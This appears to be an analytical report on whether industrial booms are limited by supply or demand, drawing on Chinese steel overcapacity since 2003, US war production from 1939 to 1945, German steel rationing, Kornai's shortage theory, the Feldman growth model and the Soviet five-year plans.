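Chinese output grew 25% in 2005. The table implies that it would have grown roughly 39% if every furnace had run at its full nominal capacity, or roughly 32% if furnaces can sustain only 95% of that capacity. Both estimates assume that the mills could have obtained enough ore, coke and electricity.

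Trade and price figures suggest that the limit on Chinese steel shifted from supply to demand between 2003 and 2005. In 2003 China imported 43 million tonnes of steel and exported 8 million. Construction used 33% more steel than the year before, and Chinese mills could not supply everything buyers wanted, or at least not in the right grades. By 2005 imports and exports were almost equal. Between March and December, prices of bars and other long products fell by about a fifth, and prices of sheet and plate fell by more than 40%. In October and November the big mills held over 60% more unsold steel than a year earlier, even though they had agreed to cut production of some products. The average profit margin of the association's members fell from 8.1% to 6.5%, and 14 of them reported losses in November. These are the usual signs of a demand limit, and they appeared while output was still growing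 25% a year.

### Tieben and the curbs of 2004

The turn from shortage to surplus followed a political decision. In 2002 a private company, Jiangsu Tieben, planned a steelworks at Changzhou, near the mouth of the Yangtze. China Daily's *Illegal land use sinks iron project* (2004) put its planned capacity at 8.4 million tonnes, equal to 3% of China's output that year, and its cost at 10.6 billion yuan, or $1.27 billion. Tieben began building in June 2003. It occupied 436 hectares illegally, had no environmental approval, and used forged documents to get some of its loans.

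According to Naughton's *Hunkering Down* (2004), Changzhou's government helped the project by falsifying accounts, pressing banks to lend, and splitting it into parts small enough to approve without asking Beijing.

Many other investors were building too. Gong and Wang (2009), in the business magazine Caijing, report that investment in steel rose 96% between 2002 and 2003 and 107% in the first quarter of 2004. The central bank had been trying to slow lending for a year, with little success. In April 2004 the State Council, China's cabinet, stopped work at Tieben and sent in investigators from nine ministries. On 26 April the Communist Party's Politburo agreed to rein in the economy. Within four days the planning commission had ordered thousands of projects suspended and re-inspected, and the banking regulator had told banks to stop lending until after the May holiday. The regulator later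 called this informal guidance.

In June, China Daily's *Eight arrested over billion-dollar steel project* (2004) reported that police had formally arrested eight Tieben managers, accusing them of evading 7 million yuan in tax, a tiny sum compared with the cost of the works. Naughton doubts that the abuses surprised anyone in Beijing, and thinks the government publicised the case to show its resolve. Chandler (2004), in *Beijing Says, Put On The Brakes--Or Else*, also saw the case as the start of a wider campaign. He quotes a UBS economist who called the campaign irrational and warned that it was already stopping worthwhile projects. In 2009 six of Tieben's furnaces were rusting near the river.

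Tieben is good evidence that officials expected too much capacity, but it also shows that investors wanted to build faster than the government would allow, and that builders were able to. Yearly additions to capacity fell from 82 million tonnes in 2003 to 55 million in 2004 and 49 million in 2005. *China Steelmaking Capacity Balloons* (2005) gives a similar figure of about 50 million for 2004. Government orders therefore caused some of the slowdown, and they are neither a demand limit nor a supply limit in the usual sense. The slowdown was brief. Sekiguchi and colleagues count 165 million tonnes added in 2006 and 2007 together, the same yearly pace as in 2003.

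The curbs also reduced demand, which is partly why steelmakers were short of buyers in 2005. Construction used more than half of China's steel, and growth in that use slowed from 33% in 2003 to 12% in 2004 and 9% in 2005. The OECD dates the surplus from the second quarter of 2004, when the government tightened its control of construction.

It was also a surplus only relative to demand in 2005. At the end of that year the planning commission wanted to limit capacity to 400 million tonnes until 2010. In 2010 Chinese mills made 639 million tonnes and Chinese buyers used 612 million. Nicholas Lardy, an American economist who studies China, told steel executives in October 2005 that the country would soon have "massive, massive excess capacity". He was eventually right, but demand first absorbed much of the new capacity.

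### Shortages behind the surplus

Beijing slowed the economy for several reasons, including inflows of foreign money and rising prices. SteelOrbis' *China restricts unauthorized steel mills* (2004) reported that the government was also closing unauthorised mills, partly to ease shortages of electricity, coal and transport. This weakens the case that demand limited the boom. If officials held back construction and steelmaking because power stations and railways couldn't keep up, the mills' lack of orders in 2005 was partly a result of supply limits upstream. One trade report cannot show how many tonnes of steel production were lost to the shortages. But the shortages mean that China could not have grown as fast as its furnace capacity alone would allow, so the 39% calculated above is probably too high.

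A shortage of power or gas can also idle a mill that has willing customers. Gas and electricity interruptions, along with political unrest, delayed one Egyptian steelworks from 2011 to 2014. African mills used 44% of their capacity in 2014, yet the continent made only 38% of the steel it used. Developing Asia outside China and India used 52% of its capacity and made 40% of its steel. Buyers in both regions wanted steel but imported most of it, either because local mills couldn't run or because imports were cheaper. Low utilisation alone therefore doesn't show that demand was weak.

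Chinese mills also depended on foreign mines. Imports supplied 38% of their iron ore in 2000 and 57% in 2004, and in 2005 China took 43% of the ore shipped worldwide. Expensive ore squeezed the mills' profits but doesn't seem to have stopped them from growing, since imports rose by 32% in 2005 and the OECD estimates that Chinese mines raised their own output by 55%. Ore use supposedly grew 42% that year while steel output grew 25%, so some of the ore probably went into stock, or the estimate for the mines was too high. Coke was plentiful, since China's ovens could make 300 million tonnes a year, about 100 million more than demand.

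Some of the idle steel capacity may have been obsolete. At the end of 2005 China had 55 million tonnes of capacity in furnaces so small that the government wanted to scrap them. Without these, year-end capacity would have been 359 million tonnes, and output of 349 million would have been 97% of it. This is an extreme case, because average capacity during 2005 exceeded output by only about 40 million tonnes, so many of the small furnaces must have been running. If mills were using furnaces that the government wanted to scrap, they can't have had much good equipment idle.

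The spare capacity was also in the wrong products. China made more bars, wire rod and plate than it used, but only about three quarters of the cold-rolled and galvanised sheet it needed for goods such as cars and appliances. A carmaker could be short of sheet while a reinforcing-bar mill had no orders.

China's boom was probably close to supply-limited in 2001 and 2002, when mills used more than 90% of their average capacity. By late 2005 it was demand-limited, though with only modest spare capacity. Between those dates, both limits mattered, and they differed by product.

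### The surplus of 2014 and the newest figures

After 2005 the surplus grew much larger. The 2005 row below uses the Chinese association's capacity figure, and the others use OECD counts.

| Year | Output (million tonnes) | Capacity (million tonnes) | Utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 349 | 414 | 84% |
| 2010 | 639 | about 790 or 1,056, depending on the count | 81% or 60% |
| 2014 | 823 | 1,140 | 72% |
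| 2025 | about 940 | 1,136 | about 82% |

China's steelmaking capacity grew 11.6% a year from 2005 to 2014, while output grew 10% a year, according to the OECD in 2016. Sekiguchi and colleagues blame the gap on overly optimistic forecasts of demand. Steel demand had collapsed in 2008, when Chinese steel prices halved within eight months, but it recovered quickly. In 2014 the property market weakened and China's steel demand fell for the first time since 1995, leaving 317 million tonnes of capacity unused.

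One test of whether idle mills could have run is whether output later rose without new capacity. In the OECD's 2021 figures, world capacity was slightly lower in 2019 than in 2014, yet output was 10% higher. China's output was also higher in 2025 than in 2014, although its capacity had hardly changed. Owners had replaced some old mills with better ones, and some production may have moved from illegal furnaces to registered plants. Even so, most of the mills idle in 2014 probably lacked buyers.

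We can infer almost nothing about the boom years from the 2014 surplus. China's capacity grew by 422 million tonnes between the end of 2009 and the end of 2014, more than all the capacity that stood idle in 2014, so every idle mill could have been built after 2009. Investors who build for a boom often finish after it has passed, so idle capacity after a boom doesn't prove that there was idle capacity at its peak.

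In 2025 the world's steel mills used 76% of their capacity. The OECD puts world excess capacity at 640 million tonnes and expects it to reach 745 million by 2028. Subtracting the World Steel Association's output figure from capacity gives only 596 million, so the OECD must have used a lower figure for output or compared capacity with demand. Nominal capacity ignores repairs, so idle mills could add even less than 596 million tonnes.

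China's utilisation looks healthy only because of exports. Chinese mills exported a record 131 million tonnes of steel in 2025. The OECD puts this at about 14% of their output, which implies that they made between 900 and 970 million tonnes in total. Without the exports they would have used only about 71% of their capacity. According to SteelOrbis' *OECD Steel Committee warns global steel excess capacity crisis deepens*, Chinese steel demand fell by an estimated 6.5% in 2025. In January 2026 the government dropped its limits on borrowing by property developers, but SteelOrbis' *Global steel demand recovery to remain weak as excess capacity crisis deepens* reports that construction remains subdued and that the OECD expects Chinese demand to fall to 818 million tonnes by 2030.

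India's steel market is very different from the world's as a whole. Its capacity grew 29% between 2021 and 2025, or 6.5% a year, and its demand has recently grown even faster. India used to export much more steel than it imported, but now imports slightly more than it exports.

### Cement kilns

Cement capacity is harder to define than steel capacity. A kiln makes clinker, which cement makers grind with gypsum and often with slag or ash. A kiln that produces a million tonnes of clinker makes enough for 1.25 million tonnes of cement if the mix is 80% clinker, and 1.54 million if it is 65%. A cement capacity figure therefore depends on the assumed share of clinker, and on whether it counts kilns or grinding mills.

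China's cement investment followed much the same course as its steel investment. According to Naughton, it doubled in 2003 and more than doubled again in the first quarter of 2004, and the curbs of that spring covered many kinds of construction that use cement. In October 2013 the State Council listed cement, along with steel, aluminium, plate glass and shipbuilding, among the industries with too much capacity. This suggests that cement makers, like steelmakers, eventually built ahead of demand. But the list doesn't give the share of kilns that stood idle in any year, and it can't show whether kilns were idle in 2004.

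Cement makers also suffer more than steelmakers when construction slows, because nearly all cement goes into construction. In 2005 construction used 55% of China's steel. If construction fell by 20% and nothing else changed, steel demand would fall by 11% and cement demand by almost 20%. Any property slump is therefore likely to leave kilns idle, even if every kiln was busy at the peak.

### Japan's boom and the slump after 1973

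Japan's mills also made more steel than forecast. They produced 93 million tonnes in 1970, over 50% more than the Japanese had expected five years earlier, so they must have had capacity for at least that much. Even if 30% of their capacity had been idle in 1965 and none in 1970, capacity would have grown nearly 10% a year. If they ran at full capacity in both years, it grew 18% a year. As in China, investors must have built much more capacity than officials expected.

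The OECD says that the next forecasts, in the 1970s, were too optimistic and drew investment into new steel plants around the world, and that the first oil shock hit as companies were lighting the new furnaces. Many Western governments intervened to protect their steelmakers, and trade disputes followed. According to *World Steel in Figures* (2007), world output grew only 1.6% a year from 1970 to 1975, 2.2% a year from 1975 to 1980 and 0.1% a year from 1980 to 1985. In 1995 it was just 5% higher than in 1980. Japan made roughly 110 million tonnes in 2005, so its output had grown by about half a percent a year since 1970.

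The builders who expanded Japan's steel mills by at least 10% a year in the late 1960s could still do so in the 1970s. The oil shock makes it harder to blame the slump on demand alone, because expensive fuel is a supply problem for steelmakers. But a shortage of furnaces cannot explain twenty years of near-stagnation, since companies were opening new ones as the slump began.

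## War production: what happened when demand was almost unlimited

Steel mills in China and Japan eventually ran short of buyers, so their records can't show how much faster they would have grown with more buyers. In a major war, a government will take nearly every aircraft, ship and shell that factories can make, and can order other customers to go without. Mobilisation is therefore close to a natural experiment, in which events change one cause while most others stay the same. If a lack of buyers had been holding industry back, output should rise during mobilisation until it reaches a supply limit, and its growth until then should show how fast supply can expand.

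The United States from 1939 to 1945 is the best case to study, because it had the world's largest industry and no enemy bombed its mills. Even there, demand wasn't quite unlimited. *War Production in 1944* (1945), the yearly report of the War Production Board, which directed American industry, shows that the war took 9% of national output in 1941 and 40% in 1944. Total output grew 22% over those three years after inflation. War output rose by $44 billion at 1939 prices, while all other output fell by $20 billion. Consumers bought only about 2% less, so most of the cut must have fallen on private building and equipment and on the peacetime work of government.

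A government at war may also want all the steel it can get without wanting many new mills. Its army needs tanks this year, and a mill that takes two years to build helps only if the war lasts longer than that.

### How much output grew

The steel and rubber figures below come from the War Production Board. The aluminium and magnesium figures come from official mineral statistics and count only new metal, not scrap. Steel is in short tons (0.907 tonnes), the unit used in the wartime arguments. The 1940 steel figure is calculated from the Board's statement that output in 1944 was a third higher.

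| Year | Steel (million short tons) | Aluminium (thousand tonnes) | Magnesium (thousand tonnes) | Synthetic rubber (thousand tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1939 | – | 149 | 3.0 | – |
| 1940 | 67 | 187 | 5.7 | – |
| 1941 | 83 | 280 | 14.8 | 8.5 |
| 1942 | 86 | 473 | 44.4 | 22.8 |
| 1943 | 89 | 835 | 167 | 235 |
| 1944 | 90 | 704 | 143 | 765 |
| 1945 | – | 449 | 29.7 | – |

Aluminium output grew 54% a year from 1939 to 1943, and magnesium output grew 172% a year. The country needed synthetic rubber because Japan had cut off most of its natural rubber supply, and synthetic output grew ninetyfold in three years from almost nothing. Steel output grew less than 3% a year from 1941 to 1944, although steel went into nearly every weapon.

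Planned capacity was larger still. Early in 1942, the Board authorised enough plants to make 2 billion pounds of aluminium and 700 million pounds of magnesium a year, according to the TIME magazine article *Metals More Magnesium*. The steel plan, described in TIME's *Paper Plans*, was to bring total capacity to 99.3 million short tons.

| Material | Planned yearly capacity | Highest output, as a yearly rate | What happened next |
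|---|---|---|---|
| Steel | 99.3 million short tons | 91 million short tons (early 1944) | Some finished plant never went into production |
| Aluminium | 907,000 tonnes | 835,000 tonnes (1943 as a whole) | About half of capacity closed during 1944 |
| Magnesium | 318,000 tonnes | 229,000 tonnes (January 1944) | The Board scheduled a cut of more than 80% |
| Synthetic rubber | – | 817,000 tonnes (late 1944) | Output was still close to its peak at the end of 1944 |

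Aluminium and magnesium output fell because the armed forces had enough. By late 1943 the air forces had so many aircraft on the way that they cut their orders, and the government's stock of aluminium piled up. Magnesium was used largely in incendiary bombs, and the need for those fell steadily during 1944. At the end of that year the government owned almost twice the magnesium reserve it had planned. Even in wartime, both metals went from being limited by supply to being limited by demand within about two years.

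### Idle plant first, new plant later

American steelmakers made 67 million tons in 1940 and 83 million in 1941, when they had capacity for about 86 million. Output rose from roughly four fifths of that capacity to about 96%, and this one-year rise made up some 70% of the increase between 1940 and 1944. The 24% growth almost exactly matched the rate first reported for China in 2005, but the Americans were mostly lighting furnaces they already had, while China's mills were adding capacity at 13% a year.

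After 1941, steelmakers needed more furnaces to make more steel, and they added them slowly. Their capacity grew by roughly 9 million tons, or about 11%, during the war.

The supply of idle workers ran out at about the same time. The War Production Board counted 5 million unemployed in 1941, 1 million in 1943 and 840,000 in 1944. Meanwhile the armed forces grew from 1.6 million to 11.4 million. This was possible because the labour force grew by about 8 million, as people who had not been looking for work took jobs or joined up. In a statistical study, *The Paradox of Planning* (1996), Landon-Lane and Rockoff found that weapons output grew fastest in months when many people were still unemployed, as one would expect if much of the early gain came from idle resources.

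Idle plant explains very little of the growth in the other three materials. Aluminium smelters made more in 1939 than in any of the previous three years, so they can't have had much spare capacity, and output then rose to 5.6 times that level. The same goes for magnesium. Synthetic rubber had hardly any plants to restart. So their growth does measure how fast people could build new plants, at least for industries of their size.

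### The fight over steel capacity

In August 1939 President Roosevelt appointed a board under Edward Stettinius of United States Steel to plan for a possible war. The board reported that the country needed no more steel or aluminium capacity. By the winter of 1940–41, steel mills were running at capacity, and TIME reported that delivery dates on new orders had slipped well into the second quarter of 1941. New Deal officials wanted more mills, but the steel industry did not.

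Roosevelt's Office of Production Management gave the question to Gano Dunn, the president of an engineering company. His first report, from around the beginning of March 1941, forecast a steel surplus of 10.1 million tons for that year and 2.1 million for 1942, after all military, export and normal civilian needs. TIME's *Good Humor Man* describes Roosevelt telling reporters that there had been a lot of loose talk about steel, and that nobody needed to set priorities for it yet. A few months later, according to TIME, Dunn issued a new report that forecast a shortage of 6.4 million tons for 1942. His forecast for that year had changed by 8.5 million tons, a tenth of the industry's capacity. Nearly all of the change must have come from a different view of demand, because nobody could have built or lost many furnaces in so short a time.

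The expansionists asked for another 30 million tons, or 35%. William Knudsen, the former head of General Motors who ran the Office, asked in TIME's *STEEL*, "What would we do with 30,000,000 tons more?" Steelmakers had reason to ask the same thing, because a mill lasts for decades, the war might be over in three years, and they had spent most of the 1930s with furnaces standing idle. They expected that extra capacity built for the war would be left over afterwards and push down prices. In July 1941 a headline in *Steel*, a trade magazine from Penton Publishing (1941), still put the needs of defence and aid to Britain at only 22% of the year's output, and on that view the answer to a shortage was to make fewer cars.

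Apart from self-interest, there was a respectable argument for this, because building new mills takes steel. When industry and government agreed in June 1941 to add 10 million tons of capacity within two years, TIME pointed out that civilians would immediately have less steel. The plan went up to 15 million tons and then back to 10 million, on top of 3 million already under construction. It was to cost the government $1.25 billion and take at least two years, so most of the new steel would arrive in the autumn of 1943 or later.

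Steel ran short in 1942. According to TIME, war agencies said that essential uses alone, with most civilian demand already gone, amounted to 117% of the country's maximum steel capacity. That would mean a shortfall of about 15 million tons, more than twice what Dunn's second report had forecast, although the agencies had good reason to exaggerate. One cause was the building programme. TIME's *Production Tripped Up* reported that war construction was taking 11 million tons of steel that year, about an eighth of output, and that half of it went into army camps and bases. TIME also reported that the mills could have made another 5 or 6 million tons in 1942 by using all of the 91 million tons of capacity in Dunn's count. The shortage was real, but it is hard to blame on a physical limit to building mills, because the industry had spent the previous two years arguing against building them.

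### Fontana and Permanente

Henry Kaiser, a builder of dams and ships, had no steel mills to protect and wanted to start one. In the spring of 1941 he asked for a government loan to build 1.5 million tons of capacity on the West Coast, but the Office of Production Management advised against it. He got the loan after the attack on Pearl Harbor. He broke ground at Fontana, east of Los Angeles, in April 1942 and started the blast furnace at the end of December. This took eight months, much faster than the two years that planners allowed for the whole steel programme.

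A single furnace doesn't show that the whole industry could have grown at that speed. TIME's *STEEL* gives its size as 1,200 tons, presumably per day, which comes to about 440,000 tons a year, or around half a percent of national steel output. Kaiser could draw on the whole country's equipment makers and construction crews, but twenty or thirty such works started in the same month would have competed for the same blowers, boilers and firebrick.

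Construction time can also understate the delay before a novel plant produces useful output. Kaiser built his magnesium plant at Permanente, further north in California, in seven months with a $9.25 million government loan. It was to reach 12,000 tons a year by March 1942, according to the original caption of an archived press photograph, Digital Commonwealth's *Magnesium Plant in California Will Double U. S. Supply*. When TIME later declared the plant "over the hump", it was making 4,500 tons a year, about a third of what Kaiser had planned. His workers had to learn how to run a new process.

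### Why magnesium grew so much faster than steel

The most important difference between magnesium and steel is size. Magnesium output rose by 164,000 tonnes between 1939 and 1943. Steel output rose by nearly ninety times as much in 1941 alone. To match magnesium's percentage growth, American steelmakers would have needed to produce nearly twice as much steel as the world made in 2025.

The government could also get steel by diverting it from civilian goods. Americans spent 60% less on cars, refrigerators and other durable goods in 1943 than in 1941, after inflation, and the steel went into ships and tanks. The government could not do this with magnesium, because civilians used almost none, so if the air force wanted 150,000 tonnes, somebody had to build plants to make it.

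Washington also removed the owners' risk. TIME's *More Aluminum* reported in 1941 that the government's lending agency had put up $250 million for aluminium plants that the state would own and private companies would run. Critics had faulted the Aluminum Company of America, or Alcoa, for expanding too slowly. Landon-Lane and Rockoff note that it built quickly once government contracts offered it good profits at little risk, and that aluminium production tripled in two years. The government put money into the steel programme too, but the new mills would threaten the post-war value of the 86 million tons of capacity that the large steel firms already owned.

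Fear of a post-war surplus was justified for magnesium, whose output was 97% lower in 1946 than in 1943. No private investor who foresaw that would have built the plants. Magnesium output could grow so fast partly because the buyer, unlike the buyers in most material booms, didn't care whether the plants ever earned a profit.

Planners also changed how much they wanted. *Magnesium* (Wilson, January 1943) records that in February 1942 the Board set a goal of 362,500 short tons a year, more than a hundred times the output of 1939, and later lowered it because other kinds of incendiary bomb worked well enough. Output never came near the original goal, but we cannot tell whether builders could have reached it, because demand was cut.

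Mines had a harder time than factories. According to the CIA's *Strategic Materials in World War II*, American mines reached their highest output early in the war but could not sustain it because they lacked skilled miners, machinery and ore that was ready to dig. Copper mines produced more than a million tons in both 1942 and 1943, and less after that. They had been working their existing deposits harder instead of opening new ones. A mine's output in a peak year may therefore overstate the output it could sustain.

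### Rationing steel, copper and aluminium

The government first tried to share out materials with priority ratings. Officials gave each contract a letter and a number, and manufacturers had to complete higher-rated orders first. Officials had little reason to give any contract less than the top rating, and soon so many orders had it that it was almost useless for deciding which to complete first. In late 1941 they split the top rating into ten levels, and then had to add new ratings above those.

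The Controlled Materials Plan, announced in November 1942, rationed tonnages instead. Each claimant agency, such as the army, the navy or the office for civilian supply, told the War Production Board how much carbon steel, alloy steel, copper and aluminium it needed. The Board compared the total with the expected supply and gave each agency an allotment. The agency divided its allotment among its main contractors, who passed parts of it to their suppliers. Each share carried a number, and a mill would fill an order only if it included that number. Anyone who cheated risked a $10,000 fine and a year in prison. The plan took partial effect on 1 April 1943 and full effect on 1 July, and by August it covered fourteen claimant agencies, according to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Interrelated Methods Distribution Materials and Fabricated Parts* (1943).

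The Board's accounts for the last quarter of 1943 show how the requests shrank on their way to the mills.

| Material | Expected supply | Agencies asked for | Board allotted | Agencies passed on to main contractors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon steel (million short tons) | 15.4 | 19.6 | 16.7 | 15.9 |
| Alloy steel (million short tons) | 2.4 | 2.9 | 2.6 | 2.4 |
| Copper, unalloyed (million pounds) | 345 | 450 | 364 | 331 |
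| Aluminium (million pounds) | 782 | 803 | 728 | 686 |

Agencies asked for 27% more carbon steel than the mills could make, but when they had to name the contractors who would use it, they could place only 3% more than the supply. They couldn't place all of the available copper and aluminium. Landon-Lane and Rockoff take this as a sign that the tickets weren't worth much, and that supply and demand were nearly in balance by then. When agencies give up nothing by asking for more, their requests are poor evidence of a supply limit. This applies equally to the 1942 claim that essential uses came to 117% of steel capacity.

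In the monthly figures, weapons output had already reached 86% of its wartime peak when the plan became compulsory. This is evidence against the view of many historians, who have credited the plan with the success of American war production because weapons output nearly doubled between 1942 and 1943. Landon-Lane and Rockoff tested for sudden changes in the growth of each kind of weapon and found that most sped up in January 1942, just after Pearl Harbor, and slowed down in late 1943 or early 1944. Only ammunition sped up again in between, in February 1943, before the plan was running. They suggest that production started slowly in 1942 because factories take time to build. They compare the mobilisation to a gold rush, because the government paid such good prices that firms and workers hurried in.

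They also argue that metal production fell after its peak only because orders fell. Copper production peaked in June 1943, aluminium in October 1943 and steel in March 1944. The argument is convincing for aluminium, but the trouble in the mines must also have reduced copper production, since the United States imported 12% more refined copper in 1944 to make up for lower output at home.

The Board judged total steel supplies adequate in 1944 and left several newly completed facilities unused. But rolling mills could not make enough sheet, pipe and wire, and the country drew down its iron ore stocks by 7 million tons that year. Coke was also short, because mines and ovens lacked workers. If steelmakers had lit every new furnace, they would soon have needed more miners. By then, shortages of engines and skilled labour were delaying shipyards more than shortages of steel.

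### Germany's steel ration

Germany began rationing steel in 1937, in peacetime, and the historian Adam Tooze tells much of the story of its war economy through that ration in *The Wages of Destruction*. The armed forces, exporters and builders together wanted more steel than the mills could supply, so a larger quota for one meant a smaller quota for another. Germany could not easily cut exports to free steel for other uses, because it imported much of its ore and needed the foreign currency that exports earned. Ore was short partly because Germany lacked the currency to buy more.

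Demand became nearly unlimited in Germany earlier than in the United States, and Germany had fewer idle resources to meet it. Military spending rose from 1% of national output in 1933 to 20% in 1938 and more than a third in the first year of the war, according to *Hitler's American dream*, a Times Higher Education review of Tooze's book. The review lists the results as inflation, currency crises and shortages of labour and raw materials. Rationing shaped Germany's whole rearmament programme, whereas in the United States it began after the worst of the shortage was over.

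German weapons output rose quickly in 1943 and 1944, and people at the time credited Albert Speer, the armaments minister. Tooze disagrees. *Harold James on Tooze* (James, 2020) reports that he attributes the increase to policies that began before Speer. Another review, the New York Sun's *On the Eve Of Destruction*, reports that Tooze found no slump in production before Speer took over, only a change of priorities in a steadily growing economy.

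If he is right, the growth of German weapons output is poor evidence of how fast German heavy industry could expand. The same caution applies to the United States. Between 1941 and 1944, American steel output rose 8%, but output of weapons and military equipment rose more than sevenfold because factories changed what they made from the steel.

### Did the war make industry less productive?

Output can rise while productivity falls. Economists measure productivity with total factor productivity, which is output divided by a combined measure of the labour and capital used. If a factory doubles its workers and machines but makes only 80% more, its total factor productivity falls by 10%.

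Field (2023), in *The decline of US manufacturing productivity between 1941 and 1948*, estimates that this measure fell by 3.7% a year in American manufacturing from 1941 to 1944, and by 5.1% a year from 1941 to 1945, a total drop of nearly a fifth in four years. He attributes the drop mainly to the war forcing manufacturers to switch suddenly from goods they knew how to make to goods they didn't, and soon afterwards to switch back. They also had to cope with losing natural rubber and, on the East Coast, petroleum.

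This contradicts a popular view of the war as a triumph of learning. Landon-Lane and Rockoff describe some of the evidence for that view. Shipyards that built the same design repeatedly needed fewer hours for each ship, and aircraft factories improved rapidly in 1943 and 1944 once each concentrated on a single model. Field doesn't deny that workers learned, but in *The economic consequences of U.S. mobilization for the Second World War*, his answer to a group of reviewers, he argues that most of what they learned applied only to particular weapons and lost its value when the country stopped making them. Both findings can be true, because every shipyard can improve while manufacturing as a whole becomes less productive, if workers keep moving from mature car plants into new shipyards.

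Field's main opponent on the longer-run effects is Robert Gordon, who argued in 2016 that mobilisation laid the foundations for postwar growth. Field (2017), in *The Impact of World War II*, replies that mass production of bombers and warships had little relevance to a peacetime economy. In *Reflections on Alexander Field’s The Economic Consequences of U.S. Mobilization*, Hugh Rockoff, who knows the wartime figures well, finds the decline in productivity surprising but calls Field's case "persuasively argued".

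The productivity figures are open to doubt because an economist has to decide how many refrigerators a bomber is worth. The bomber's price is a poor guide, since the government often paid whatever it cost to make plus a profit. Simon Kuznets, who built the early American national accounts, thought that war industries in the first half of 1943 were only about 75% as efficient as similar peacetime industries had been in 1939. He stressed that this was partly conjecture, but it points in the same direction as Field's estimate.

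Field's argument applies less directly to steel mills, which make much the same product in war and peace, than to the machinery and construction firms that any rapid expansion depends on. Those firms would have to change what they make very quickly, as American manufacturers did in 1942. If productivity was falling during the war, as Field argues, manufacturers must have increased output by using more people and more machines for longer hours, which they could do only while more workers and machines were available.

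### How close the war came to a physical limit

The approved steel programme would have raised capacity by about 15% in two years, or 7% a year. The 30 million tons the expansionists wanted, built over the same two years, would have raised it by 16% a year. At the programme's cost of $125 per ton of yearly capacity, they would have cost $3.75 billion, less than a third of what the country spent on war construction in 1942 alone. The Americans could evidently build on a much larger scale than the steel programme required, but they put the effort into camps, airfields and weapons plants.

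This doesn't prove that 16% was possible. A crew that can put up barracks can't necessarily build a coke oven, and the machine tools that would have made parts for blast furnaces were already making parts for tanks. More mills would also have needed more ore, coal and miners. But planners wanted the most weapons by about 1944, not the fastest growth in steel capacity, and a mill that would open in late 1943 was a doubtful use of steel in 1941. As victory came closer, they cut back almost all building, and war construction fell from $12.7 billion in 1942 to $3.0 billion in 1944. Steel capacity therefore probably grew much more slowly than American industry could have managed if more steel had been the goal.

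Aluminium, magnesium and rubber come closer to showing what builders can do when someone else takes the risk, and even these programmes ended early for lack of need. Their growth rates are much harder to extend to a whole economy. Like world aluminium between 1933 and 1943, all three industries were small enough to draw on the rest of the economy, which still had idle workers in 1941. Their processes were mostly known before the war, although some had never run on a large scale. The United States could also restart an idle fifth of its steel industry, which an economy already running at full capacity could not do. A self-reinvesting economy would have the advantage of putting most of its steel into new productive capital, whereas the United States in 1943 shipped much of its steel overseas and fired it in combat.

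## Central planning: growth pushed to the limit by order

American steelmakers held back during the war because they knew the orders would stop. In the Soviet Union and Mao's China, the state wanted as much steel as it could get, even in peacetime. Planners decided how many mills to build, and no mill manager had to worry that a surplus would push down prices. If a lack of buyers usually limits industry, these economies should have grown as fast as supply allowed.

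### Why planned economies ran short of everything

In a 1979 article in *Econometrica* and his book *Economics of Shortage* (1980), the Hungarian economist János Kornai called capitalist economies demand-constrained and socialist ones resource-constrained. These terms are close to what this report means by demand-limited and supply-limited. According to Marginal Revolution's *Janos Kornai and the soft budget constraint* (2021), Kornai held that capitalist economies constantly produce too much, while centrally planned ones constantly have more demand than they can meet.

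Kornai traced the shortages to what he called the soft budget constraint. Suppose a new furnace would cost 100 and earn back only 80. A private owner who has to bear the loss won't build it. The manager of a state steelworks can expect the ministry to cover the missing 20, and a bigger works brings him more staff and influence, so he asks for the furnace. Every other manager does the same, so demand for investment has almost no limit. Since the state also fixes prices, a shortage doesn't raise the price of steel and drive some buyers away. Instead, buyers queue, accept the wrong grade, or hoard whatever they can get in case they need it later.

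Hoarding makes shortages worse and hard to measure. Queues are long partly because buyers lose nothing by asking for more than they need, as with the inflated requests of American war agencies.

Kornai described the normal state of each system, and there are exceptions, such as copper, which was limited by supply for years after 2003 in a market economy. But his theory gives a good reason to treat planned economies as a test of supply.

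### Feldman's growth model

In 1928 Grigory Feldman, an economist at the Soviet planning agency Gosplan, modelled how fast an economy could grow if planners could direct its investment. The American economist Evsey Domar restated the model in 1957 and made it known in the West. In the model, one sector makes capital goods, such as machines and buildings, and the other makes consumer goods. Capital goods can go to either sector, but once installed they stay in that sector.

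The lecture notes *Simple Equations of the Fel'dman Model* use three quantities. Let α be the share of capital goods that goes back into making capital goods, a the yearly output from one unit of capital, and δ the share of capital that wears out each year. If new machines start work the year after they are made, then in the capital-goods sector:

capital next year = (1 − δ + αa) × capital this year

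growth rate = αa − δ

Planners can't easily change a or δ, but they can choose α. Suppose each unit of capital produces 0.5 units a year in both sectors, and 5% of capital wears out each year. The capital-goods sector starts with 20 units of capital and the consumer sector with 80, so people consume 40 units in the first year.

| Share put back (α) | Growth of capital-goods sector | Consumption after 5 years | Consumption after 10 years |
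|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5% a year | 51 | 65 |
| 50% | 20% a year | 48 | 80 |
| 80% | 35% a year | 40 | 73 |
| 100% | 45% a year | 31 | 24 |

With a share of 50%, people have less to consume from the second year to the seventh than with 20%, and more from the eighth year on. With 100%, consumption shrinks as the old consumer-goods factories wear out, while the capital-goods sector grows at 45% a year. This is the highest rate these numbers allow, and a simple version of the maximum self-reproduction rate.

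The 45% figure is only as reliable as the invented numbers used to calculate it. The model also makes three assumptions that the Soviet Union tested in practice: labour is always available, capital goods are interchangeable, and workers can live on shrinking consumption.

### The first two five-year plans

In their first serious draft, in 1926, the planners expected industrial growth to slow, according to *The Background of the Piatiletka*. Industry had been restarting old factories, and few were left to restart. By the time the government approved the first five-year plan in the spring of 1929, the targets were far higher. Hunter's *The Overambitious First Soviet Five-Year Plan* compares them with actual results. The figures are for 1933, with 1928 as 100.

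| Sector | Target | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Industry | 236 | 213 (official) or 149 (Western estimate) |
| Construction | 353 | 155 |
| Transport and communications | 183 | 222 |
| Agriculture | 155 | 82 |

The two figures for industry differ mainly because many products were new, and the total depends on the prices used to add them up.

The first plan called for 10.4 million tonnes of steel by 1932–33. Mills made 5.9 million tonnes in 1932, so they achieved about a quarter of the planned increase. The second plan called for 17 million tonnes in 1937, and mills made 17.7 million. Hunter notes that most of the large construction projects were still unfinished when the first plan ended, so some of the steel made under the second plan came from works begun under the first. It is therefore fairer to take the two plans together. From 1928 to 1937, Soviet steel output grew by about 17% a year.

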